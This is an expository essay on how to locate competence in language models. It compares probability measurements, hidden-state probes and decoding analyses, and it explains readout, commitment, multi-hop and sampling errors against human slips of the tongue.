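### What competence could be in a language model

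Linguists can ask native speakers, including themselves, whether a sentence sounds right. Researchers who study a language model first have to decide what counts as its competence. Some look at the probabilities it gives to sentences, some at its hidden states, and some at what it can do when they remove obstacles.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model has learned English grammar. One way is to ask which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other is to feed in both sentences and check which one gets the higher probability. For a model that works from left to right, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

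$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Suppose that after "Every child", a model gives "has" a probability of 0.04 and "have" a probability of 0.001. It gives "studied" a probability of 0.002 after "Every child has" and 0.001 after "Every child have". Both sentences start with "Every child", so the probability of those words cancels, and "Every child has studied" is (0.04 × 0.002) / (0.001 × 0.001) = 80 times as probable as "Every child have studied". This ratio doesn't depend on how the model would answer if asked which sentence is grammatical.

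The six models in the study, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families, are now mainly of historical interest. Their probabilities nearly always gave better results than their answers to questions. The two measures also agreed less as the questions became less like plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not prove that a model has failed to learn the rule. They suggested that a model's competence, if it has one, could naturally be located in the probabilities it gives to strings of words, and that its prompted answers are performance.

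This fits Chomsky's warning about what speakers say they know. People follow grammatical rules they cannot state, but it is also possible, though less familiar from human grammar, to state a rule and fail to follow it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models that correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it.

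String probabilities measure competence less well outside grammar, because they also reflect what people tend to write. A false sentence that many people repeat could well be more probable than a true one that few people write. Comparing sentences that differ in a single word reduces this problem but does not remove it.

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, looked for competence in hidden states instead. They used the basic and chat versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. From the hidden state at the end of each sentence, they trained probes to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. A probe can succeed by exploiting quirks of the test sentences, so the researchers also trained one on random numbers assigned to each sentence and corrected the score:

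$$\text{corrected score} = s\left(1+\frac{0.5-r}{0.5}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score on real hidden states and $r$ is its score on random numbers. If $s$ is 0.95 and $r$ is at the chance level of 0.5, the adjusted score stays at 0.95. If $r$ is 0.6, the adjusted score falls to 0.76.

On syntax, the probes scored 97% on average, while direct questions to the models gave 56.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. String probabilities scored in between. The probes did worse on meaning, for example on whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks. The comparison of base and chat models is perhaps the best evidence for a distinction like Chomsky's. Training the models to follow instructions hardly changed the probe scores but clearly improved the models' answers to questions about grammar. The models seem to have had the information already, and the training seems to have made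 it easier to use.

He and colleagues overstate their case when they propose the probe scores as a reliable "ground truth" for competence. The probes were trained on labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, while the models answered without any, which may explain some of the 41-percentage-point gap. In addition, Chomsky used "competence" to mean a system of rules that speakers use when they talk, so information that a probe can find but the model never uses would not qualify.

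Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its hidden state by changing that state. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment with a small model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could recover the position of the pieces from its hidden states. When the researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even though the list of moves had not changed. In Anscombe's terms, the internal board was a record of the game that also guided the output.

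### Removing obstacles

A third account defines competence by what a system could do in better conditions. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect the difference between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, and describes three kinds of obstacle that can hide that competence.

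| Obstacle | A human case | A model case |
|---|---|---|
| Extra demands of the task | A child fails a test because the question is worded confusingly | A model gives grammatical sentences the higher probability but fails when it has to choose "1" or "2" |
| Too little computation | A student cannot solve a problem mentally but solves it on paper | A model fails when it answers at once but succeeds after writing out steps |
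| Interference | A bilingual child struggles to name something in one language because the word in the other gets in the way | Memorised answers override a general method that the network has also learned |

Extra demands can be easy to miss when they affect only one side of a comparison. In one study, people did better than language models on verb agreement in nested sentences, the kind Chomsky used as an example. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

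Models' long-standing trouble with counting the r's in "strawberry" is a similar case. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to its letters. They compare the failure to a perceptual problem. A person who miscounts the letters on a blurred sign may still be able to count.

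The example of interference comes from small networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a network could form a general method for these sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. It improved later in training, when the memorised answers faded. Millière and Rathkopf take this as a case in which the network had the competence before it could show it.

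Interference is the closest of the three obstacles to what happens when "cat" beats "dog", since two processes compete for one output. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that poor test conditions and poor methods of reading out a model's answers are not the same as performance failures in Chomsky's sense, which in people often come from temporary causes. He finds a closer match in competing circuits, and in cases where researchers intervene on a model's internal states and find that it has misrepresented a grammatical feature. The memorised sums, however, interfered over a whole period of training, not just on one attempt.

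The definition by capacity has its own weakness, because "ideal conditions" can include too much help. A prompt that contained the answer would improve almost any model's score without revealing a competence. A fair aid removes an obstacle without supplying the content under test. Lampinen's examples probably meet this condition, since they showed the models the task but not the answers to the new sentences. Millière and Rathkopf add that a competence has to be general. A model that looked up each sum in a table of memorised answers would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

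### Katzir's objection

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. In a 2023 paper that Hu and Levy discuss, he argues that their behaviour directly reflects their competence, and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". A person who misreads a nested sentence can recover with more time or a pencil, but a model computes its next-word probabilities from its weights and the preceding text, so computing them again gives the same numbers. Katzir concludes that extra time and resources do not help the model.

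A model's weights and input determine its probabilities, but a predictable error can still arise in producing the answer rather than in working it out. A pocket calculator with one broken bar in its display, so that every 8 looks like a 6, will show 5 + 3 = 6 every time, even though its circuits add correctly.

The claim about time and resources is easier to test, and it held only for a model that had to answer at once. Such a model has a fixed number of layers, and a second pass over the same input adds nothing. Theoretical work that Millière and Rathkopf cite shows that, in a single pass, transformers cannot solve many problems that require a long sequence of steps. But if the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next pass, so each written step gives the model more computation.

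Reasoning models are trained to work this way. In experiments that Millière and Rathkopf describe, the same model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when researchers let it generate more reasoning before answering. The improvement can't have come from new knowledge, because the model's weights stayed the same between attempts.

Another experiment shows that the extra computation need not be in words. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can pass its hidden state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. One test sentence described someone who put glow sticks in jars to make small lamps, then had to get larger jars because something was too big. With few rounds of computation, the model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks" as the thing that was too big. With more rounds, it ranked "glow sticks", the correct answer, higher. This is much like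 what happens when a reader misunderstands a sentence and then works it out.

Katzir could reply that the written steps create a new, more capable system instead of revealing what the model could already do. Van Duijn and colleagues raise the related question of whether to study a model alone or together with its tools and external notes. But linguists still credit a person with the competence when that person solves a nested sentence on paper. The steps a model writes come from the same weights as its first answer, whereas a hint from a researcher could bring in the missing content. The objection therefore fails as a general claim about language models.

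It may still be right about particular errors. Even with extra steps, o1 was still biased toward probable answers. Van Duijn and colleagues add that in reasoning models, the length of the reasoning also depends on how probable the answer is as text.

An improvement with more steps also does not turn the earlier wrong answer into a slip. A student who fails a long multiplication mentally and then succeeds on paper did not have the right answer in mind and say another. They had not worked it out yet. In the same way, a model that needs a hundred written steps to solve a problem may have had no right answer anywhere in its hidden states when it answered at once. It had the capacity to find the answer, but the first condition for a slip is that the right content was already there. (Reasoning can also help a model produce a fact that it has stored, which is a separate effect.)

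### Errors that recur every time

Corder's test is whether an error is occasional or systematic. For a model, the result depends on what counts as another trial. If each rerun counted as a new trial, every error under greedy decoding would be systematic. Researchers therefore need to vary something between trials, by giving the model new problems of the same kind, rewording the old ones, or sampling its answers at random.

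Qwen3-0.6B's 600 wrong answers on the logic problems are clearly systematic by this standard. A model that independently answered YES to each invalid conclusion with probability 0.9 would do so 600 times in a row less than once in 10^27 attempts. In a capture error, a strong habit can occasionally displace the word a speaker intended, whereas this model gave the habitual answer all 600 times.

The result rules out a slip in Corder's sense, but the model may still have had the information. Chomsky listed errors "random or characteristic" among the things that separate performance from competence, so a regular error can also belong to performance. For example, readers regularly fail on doubly nested sentences that their grammar covers. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point about biases in human reasoning, such as people sometimes judging that two things together are more likely than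 one of them alone, which cannot be true. Psychologists conclude that people use a different shortcut in some contexts, not that they are incapable of reasoning about such combinations.

Two questions therefore need separate answers: whether the error recurs, and whether the right content was available when it happened.

| | Right content available | Right content missing |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional error | A speaker says "cat" for "dog" | A pupil guesses at capital cities and is sometimes wrong |
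| Systematic error | The calculator shows every 8 as a 6 | A learner who has never met "went" always says "goed" |

Only the speaker in this table has slipped. People would say the calculator has a fault. One reason to distinguish a slip from a fault is that people usually judge what a speaker was set to say partly from what the speaker normally says. The speaker who says "cat" calls dogs "dogs" on nearly every other occasion. Qwen3-0.6B never answered NO, so its behaviour gives no sign that it was set to answer NO when a conclusion did not follow, whatever its prompt asked.

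Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains how accurate information can produce regular failure. A traveller with a correct map of Toronto who always holds it the wrong way round will get lost again and again. The map still represents the city, but the traveller uses it incorrectly. A language model could likewise represent the right answer and apply a procedure that turns it into a wrong one. Yetman's argument is about what it takes to represent something, and he does not claim that any particular model goes wrong this way.

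A systematic error of this kind is better called a readout failure if the right information reached the model's late hidden states or output scores. The readout is the step from the final hidden state to the chosen token. It could fail every time if, for example, the score for YES started so much higher than the score for NO that the evidence for NO was never enough to reverse the order. If a probe finds the right answer only in the middle layers, the model may have lost it before the readout, so "systematic error" is the safer description.

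"Bias" is also a fair word for the YES answers, but it describes only their pattern. The same bias may have masked a lack of knowledge on the maze problems, but on the logic problems it masked a verdict that the probe could read.

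## How a correct answer is lost at the output step

The probe on Qwen3-0.6B worked best at layer 18 of 28, so the model could still lose the verdict in the last ten layers or the readout. Villuri and colleagues traced the verdict through these stages and found most of it still present in the scores for YES and NO. The model lost it only when it turned those scores into an answer. In other experiments, a rival token scored higher than the right answer, or the model worked out an intermediate step too late to use it. Random sampling can also replace a right answer after the network has finished computing.

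### A threshold in the wrong place

If a decoding program can choose only between YES and NO, its choice depends on a single number, the logit margin:

$$m = (w_{\text{YES}} - w_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the final hidden state, and $w_{\text{YES}}$ and $w_{\text{NO}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two tokens. Greedy decoding outputs YES when the margin $m$ is above zero. YES is $e^m$ times as probable as NO, so a margin of 3 makes YES about 20 times as probable.

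On the 1,200 logic problems, the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. Most of the information the probe detected had therefore reached the output scores. But the margin was above zero on every problem and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If margins like these followed a normal distribution, only about two in a million would fall below zero and produce a NO.

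Six made-up margins show how moving the threshold can repair the answers.

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with the threshold at 0 | Answer with the threshold at 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.5 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.0 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.1 | YES | YES (wrong) |
| Invalid | 2.6 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 2.2 | YES | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. With the threshold at zero, three of the six answers are right. Moving the threshold to 2.93 raises that to five without changing any margin.

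Villuri and colleagues made the same repair on the real margins by fitting one threshold, holding out each logical structure in turn as they had for the probe. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, so an answer counted as YES only if YES was at least about 19 times as probable as NO.

Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labelled examples, but it required knowing that half the conclusions were valid, which a user would not normally know. Estimating the offset by replacing the problem with placeholder text gave an accuracy of only 55.9%.

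Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 82%. The problems stayed in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.79, so the examples mostly shifted the scores instead of improving the model's judgement. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold achieved. The extra steps probably added computation.

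### Three explanations for the same useless answers

A model that answers YES to everything could have any of three problems. Villuri and colleagues distinguish them by comparing the margin with a probe.

| Diagnosis | Probe | Margin | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Moving the threshold |
| Misaligned | Ranks well | Near chance | Reading or changing the internal states |
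| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that only reads out what the model has computed |

Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated on the logic problems. It was also slightly misaligned, since the probe ranked conclusions better than the margin did. On the longer maze problems, where the probe found little, the margin had an AUC of only 0.54. On mazes with two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The model seems to have worked out part of the answer on these shorter mazes, but some of that did not reach the output scores.

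The threshold problem disappeared in larger models of the same family.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy when the model writes freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

When the models wrote freely, the 8B model did worse than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. It was 93.7% accurate on the others. This is also a failure at the output step, but it happens because the model doesn't follow the requested format. Moving a threshold helps only because it ignores what the model wrote.

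The 4B model still occasionally encoded the right verdict but gave the wrong one. On the 82 problems it got wrong, a probe trained on problems with other logical structures gave the right verdict 63.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### How wording moves the threshold

The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and both orders of the options, for 120 combinations. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however well the model ranked the conclusions. The ranking changed much less than the offset from prompt to prompt.

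An offset matters less when the evidence is strong. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), models judged moral dilemmas under different framings. The yes-no bias vanished on dilemmas where a model clearly favoured one verdict and was large where the model was close to a tie. In the logic problems, an extreme case, the offset outweighed the evidence every time.

*RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "No" on yes-no questions in all the models it covers, though larger and instruction-tuned models are generally more balanced. A single shift in the scores can correct such a lean, but it cannot add information. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes models that give the same label to almost everything. Shifting the scores balanced the labels, but in nine conditions the shifted scores still did not depend on the question, so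 the answers were guesses.

Whether a model's lean toward one answer is a bias also depends on how often that answer is right. A model that answers NO to 80% of questions is not biased if NO is the right answer to 80% of them. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) makes this point about multiple-choice questions, and its correction assumes that each of the four options is right equally often.

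A stranger failure occurred with arbitrary labels, when the 4B model was instructed to answer "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they did not. One order of the options gave a margin AUC of 0.03, which means the model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the labels the wrong way round. No threshold can fix this, because valid conclusions now tend to score lower than invalid ones. Someone who says "like" for "hate" makes a similar slip, but the model did this across a whole set of problems.

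Unfamiliar labels may also explain part of a gap reported in *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on four models to detect what a user's request would require, such as looking up current information or changing a booking. The probes assigned all three labels correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. The models did much worse when asked to classify the same requests after seeing four examples. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, so they had far more information about how the researchers used the labels.

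### What probes can miss when answers are long

One-word answers suit this kind of research because the answer itself contains few clues that a probe could use. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write conclusions in full, and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. They then trained a classifier using only visible features of the written answers, ten in all, including length and format.

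For the 4B model, this simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.947, while the probe on hidden states reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so many of the errors were obvious from the text. A successful probe here may be detecting that the answer looks unfinished, not that the model has a correct verdict it did not give.

How researchers mark answers can create a similar illusion. If they count an answer as correct because it shares keywords with the reference answer, a probe can succeed by detecting those keywords. When two other language models marked the answers instead, the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and which classifiers worked also changed.

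### Whether the YES answers were slips

The YES answers clearly meet the condition that execution failed between the content and the output, and the content was usually present. They also seem to have served no aim. The base version of the 0.6B model already leaned towards YES by 2.6 standard deviations before any training on human preferences, which counts against the suspicion that this training had taught the model to agree with people.

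The condition still in doubt is whether the model was set to express the verdict. It could give both answers when the prompt included four examples, which is some evidence that the prompt without examples failed to bring out an ability the model had. The nearest human case is still a capture error.

These results are strong evidence that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one, but weak evidence about how often this happens in today's largest models. The problems were synthetic and in English, the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and on the standard prompt the failure had disappeared by 4 billion. The researchers also moved the threshold outside the network without finding what inside it produced the offset.

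### When the right answer splits its vote

An answer to a factual question can have several names. "Saint Basil's Cathedral" and "St Basil's Cathedral" refer to the same building, but they begin with different tokens. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, so an answer whose probability is split among several names can lose to a less probable answer with only one name.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured this by adding up the probability of every token that could begin an accepted name for the right answer:

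$$P_{\text{mass}}(c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} p(v)$$

Here $c$ is the answer, $S_c$ is the set of first tokens of its accepted names, and $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at the step where the model commits to an answer. In the paper's example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral.

| First token | Answer it counts towards | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Saint | Right answer | 0.244 |
| C | Right answer | 0.131 |
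| St | Right answer | 0.115 |
| Mos | Rival answer | 0.312 |

The right answer had a total probability of 0.501, including a little beyond its three main tokens. That is well above the rival's 0.312, but "Mos" was more probable than any single token for the right answer, so the model output "Mos".

Greedy decoding will make this error every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would start the right answer in about half of all attempts. Lowering the temperature, which people do to make models more reliable, would make the error more likely here. At temperature 0.5, the program in effect squares each probability and rescales the results. The right tokens together then have about 0.92 times the probability of "Mos", down from 1.6 times at temperature 1.

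One fix is to group tokens by the answer they begin and choose the most probable group. This would work in this example, but the decoding program would first need to recognise that "Saint", "C" and "St" begin names for the same building. Yeom and colleagues could group tokens easily because their datasets listed the accepted answers.

### Wrong answers with the right one among the candidates

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2 when the model committed to an answer. They gave each of nine instruction-tuned models 3,000 short factual questions and used greedy decoding. The table shows six of the nine models.

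| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong from the first token | Went wrong later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 | 539 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 | 479 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

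Larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors had the right answer among the candidates. This could be because larger models have learned more facts, so they give the right answer some probability more often. With a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the share still rose from 7% in the smallest Llama model to 37% in the largest.

The last column includes roughly 80% of commitment failures, but it is much weaker evidence that the model had the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "Adam Smith" and the model writes "Adam Levine". It gave "Adam" a high probability, perhaps only because it was about to name Levine, but the sum still counts that probability towards Adam Smith. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the sum cannot distinguish this case from one where the model had the right answer.

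Some of these later errors may be correct answers. The researchers marked an answer wrong if it did not match any name on the dataset's list, so a correct name missing from the list would count as an error. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the first two tokens of 77% to 83% of the answers in this column matched the start of an accepted name.

Failures on the first token are better evidence, because the model gave the right answer substantial probability and then started a different one. They made up 10.2% of Llama-3.1-70B's wrong answers and 6.0% of Qwen2.5-72B's. These figures are much lower than 47% and 41%, but they are a fairer estimate of how often the model knew the right answer and chose another at the output step.

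### What usually beats the right answer

In large models, the rival token usually outranks the right answer because it is more probable than all the answer's spellings combined, not because the answer's probability is split among them. Among first-token failures in Qwen2.5-72B, the most probable spelling typically held 99.9% of the right answer's total probability, and the rival token had about 1.65 times that total.

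Grouping the spellings would therefore help little. When Yeom and colleagues tried an automatic version of this, it corrected only about 2% of first-token failures in the largest instruction-tuned models, compared with 6% to 7% in the base versions, where the probability was more spread out.

One of the paper's comparisons overstates the effect of splitting probability among different spellings of the right answer. It compares 128 first-token failures in Qwen3.5-9B with 840 correct answers, all above the 0.2 cutoff. The top spelling of the right answer averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers, which the paper describes as the same amount of probability spread more thinly. But its later analysis gives totals across spellings of about 0.26 and 0.79, so the right answer mostly lost because the model gave it less probability overall.

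Instruction tuning seems to make the wrong choice more decisive. Within first-token failures, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 to 0.57 across the instruction-tuned Qwen models but stayed near 0.30 in base models. However, instruction tuning does not explain why commitment failures become more common with size, because large base models had many of them too. Their share was 42% in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 40% in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B.

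The evidence for longer answers is harder to use because Yeom and colleagues report two results that cannot both be true of the same responses. They had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500 questions in full sentences and looked at the point where it named the answer. They report in one place that the right answer still had an average probability of 0.77 when the model named a wrong one, and in another that the right answer had almost no probability throughout.

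The cathedral example is close to a slip of the tongue. The right answer had more support than any other, but the decoding program picked another because of a fault in how it compared tokens. The error resembles a word substitution. People can also blend competing words, as in "clarinola", but a model is less able to do this because it picks whole tokens.

A more typical first-token failure does not meet the condition that the model was set to express the right answer. In the spreading-activation account, "dog" starts ahead of "cat" and noise reverses the order. Here the wrong answer was already ahead, and greedy decoding selected it without adding noise. An answer that starts with "Adam" and continues with a more familiar surname is closer to a capture error, if the model was set to express "Adam Smith".

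### When the middle step arrives too late

Some questions require two facts, one after the other. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If it must answer immediately, it has to do both steps within its layers. Too few layers may then remain to complete the second step, or those layers may lack the stored facts it needs.

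In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions on which models could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them. They used Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a different prompt and has the model generate a description of what that state encodes. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, Lennon typically became readable around layer 8, at the end of the phrase about the song. On questions the model answered correctly, Yoko Ono became readable around layer 17, at the end of the whole question.

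The researchers then tested whether more layers would help. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the rest of the model again. This method, which they called back-patching, lets the model use its earlier layers again, this time on the result of the later ones.

Back-patching produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of the questions that models had got wrong, depending on the model and position. But a question counted as repaired if any pair of an earlier and a later layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The experimenter could also check each result against the right answer, which a user could not do. Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a way to study models and say that it is not yet a practical method for answering questions.

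Mor Geva, one of the researchers, suggested in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* that larger models still have this problem because they tend to use about half their layers to find the first fact, however many layers they have. In Geva's words, "there is nothing that pushes the model to do it with fewer layers". Other researchers have since tried to let models return to their earlier layers. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) cites work in which letting lower layers attend to higher ones improved answers to questions of this kind, and itself studies models that run the same layers repeatedly.

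A stronger test is to insert the intermediate answer directly into the model at different layers and see where it comes too late to help. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B. Inserting the correct intermediate answer between layers 2 and 10 raised accuracy on the second step from at most 6% to at least 20%, but inserting it in late layers did not help. Even with the intermediate answer given in the question, accuracy on these models was only 22% to 34%, so its late arrival was not the only difficulty.

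Shi also found a gap between stating a fact and using it. After extra training on the made-up fact that a person was now a citizen of Japan, a model could reproduce that fact, but when asked for the head of state of the person's country, it often gave the leader of the old country. The training had changed the model's output without changing the internal description of the country that it used to find the head of state.

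On 213 such questions, Qwen2.5-7B was 30% accurate after ordinary training. Training that also pushed the internal description towards the model's usual one for the new country raised accuracy to 71%. Directly inserting the new country's description also supported the explanation, raising accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the description of the old country or an unrelated country never gave more than 20%.

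### Limits of the "too late" explanation

Models do not always work through the steps in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes to find the layers at which answers became readable on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at about layer 4 on average and the first intermediate answer at about layer 6. On two-step questions, the intermediate answer became readable first, as expected.

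They propose that early layers recall several related facts at once, and later attention picks out the useful ones. If so, a model can fail because it recalls the final answer too weakly in the early layers, and back-patching works by strengthening that recall. Biran and colleagues propose a different order of steps, but under both accounts a model can have all the facts and still fail to combine them in the layers available.

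Newer models do much better on two-step questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4.

Gemini scored 60% when a list of numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, and 46% without the list. The numbers contained no useful facts, but they gave the model more token positions at which to compute. That fits the idea that some failures come from too little computation. The test could not fully switch off Gemini's reasoning, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its score.

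Most failures of this kind are not slips, because the model may never have encoded the right final answer. A model that finds Lennon but not Yoko Ono has answered after completing only the first of two steps. Patchscopes found the right final answer in 33% to 65% of the cases the model got wrong, but the method lets the model process the copied state further, and the model may have completed the second step only then.

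Shi reports one error that a person might also make. The models that had learned a new fact gave the intermediate answer in 25% to 56% of their errors, for example answering "Japan" when asked for a head of state. A person's quick correction would show that they had known the leader's name, but there is no comparable evidence that these models had found it.

### When random sampling picks the wrong token

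If the right token has a probability of 0.9, sampling at temperature 1 picks another token one time in ten. The chance of getting ten such choices right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A model can therefore give the right token the highest probability at every step and still make at least one error in about 65% of attempts.

Temperature changes this risk by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The size of the effect depends on how the remaining 0.1 is split among other tokens. The table compares one other token at 0.1 with 100 unlikely tokens at 0.001 each.

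| Temperature | Chance of error with one rival | Chance of error with 100 unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 77% |

A high temperature is especially damaging when there are many unlikely tokens, because it raises the probability of all of them. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that this tail of unlikely tokens is unreliable and can spoil text even at temperature 1. Many decoding programs therefore exclude the least likely tokens before sampling.

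*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested such rules by making models write 16,000 tokens. At temperature 2, several rules produced nonsense from the first paragraph. A rule whose set of allowed tokens stays the same at every temperature kept the text about as good as at temperature 1.

The paper attributes failures in long texts to small sampling errors that accumulate, each moving the model further from the kind of text it was trained on. The results at temperature 2 fit this explanation. But at temperature 1, quality fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 under every sampling rule, including the strict ones, so something other than unlikely tokens probably contributed to the decline.

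Most tokens in a text carry much less risk than 0.9 suggests. Yeom and colleagues describe responses in which the next token is nearly certain at most steps, with a few points where several continuations are plausible. A different wording at one of those points may do no harm, but a different name can change the answer.

Repeating the question helps with sampling errors but not with the YES answers, because Qwen3-0.6B would still answer YES. If each attempt is independently right with probability 0.9, the majority of five attempts will be right 99.1% of the time. In the cathedral example, repeated sampling could recover the right answer if someone counted the different names for that answer together.

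Sampling errors are the closest match to saying "cat" for "dog", because chance overrides a right answer that was the most probable. The error also serves no aim. But two of the four conditions are less clearly met than they seem. Execution failed in the sense that a user asked the whole system, including the decoding program, for the right answer and the draw produced a wrong one. Someone could object that the decoding program worked as designed, since it is meant to pick less probable tokens sometimes.

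A model that gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1 as the capital of Australia may do so because its training text contained conflicting information. If so, sampling "Sydney" would result partly from uncertainty about the fact and only partly from chance, whereas the speaker who said "cat" had no uncertainty about the animal.

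## Facts a model has stored but cannot start to say

In the cathedral example, the right answer had half of the probability, but the model still gave a wrong one. In many other errors, the right answer has almost no probability, even though other tests indicate that the model has stored the fact. People experience something similar when they are sure they know a name but can't say it.

### The missing word

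*The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (Brown and McNeill, 1966) describes a way to produce this state on purpose. The researchers read the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 students. Students who could not recall a word but felt it was about to come wrote down guesses at its first letter and number of syllables, along with any similar words that came to mind. They reported 360 such states. In 233 of them, the student later recalled the word they had been trying to find or recognised it when the experimenter read it out, so the researchers could compare it with what the student had written.

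| Property of the missing word | Direct guesses that were right | Matches among words of similar sound | Matches among words of similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 57% | 49% | 8% |
| Number of syllables | 57% | 48% | 20% |

The last column is a rough baseline, because those words came to mind in the same state but were related to the target by meaning. Students trying to recall "sampan", a flat-bottomed boat, thought of "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong", which sound similar, and "barge", "houseboat" and "junk", which are similar in meaning. They clearly knew some of the word's form even though they couldn't recall the word itself.

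People in this state can also tell that the words they come up with are wrong. One of the two researchers was trying to remember the name of a street and thought of Congress, Corinth and Concord. According to *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, he knew these were wrong, and when he looked up the name, it was Cornish. Brown and McNeill described the feeling of a student searching for a word as "something like the brink of a sneeze".

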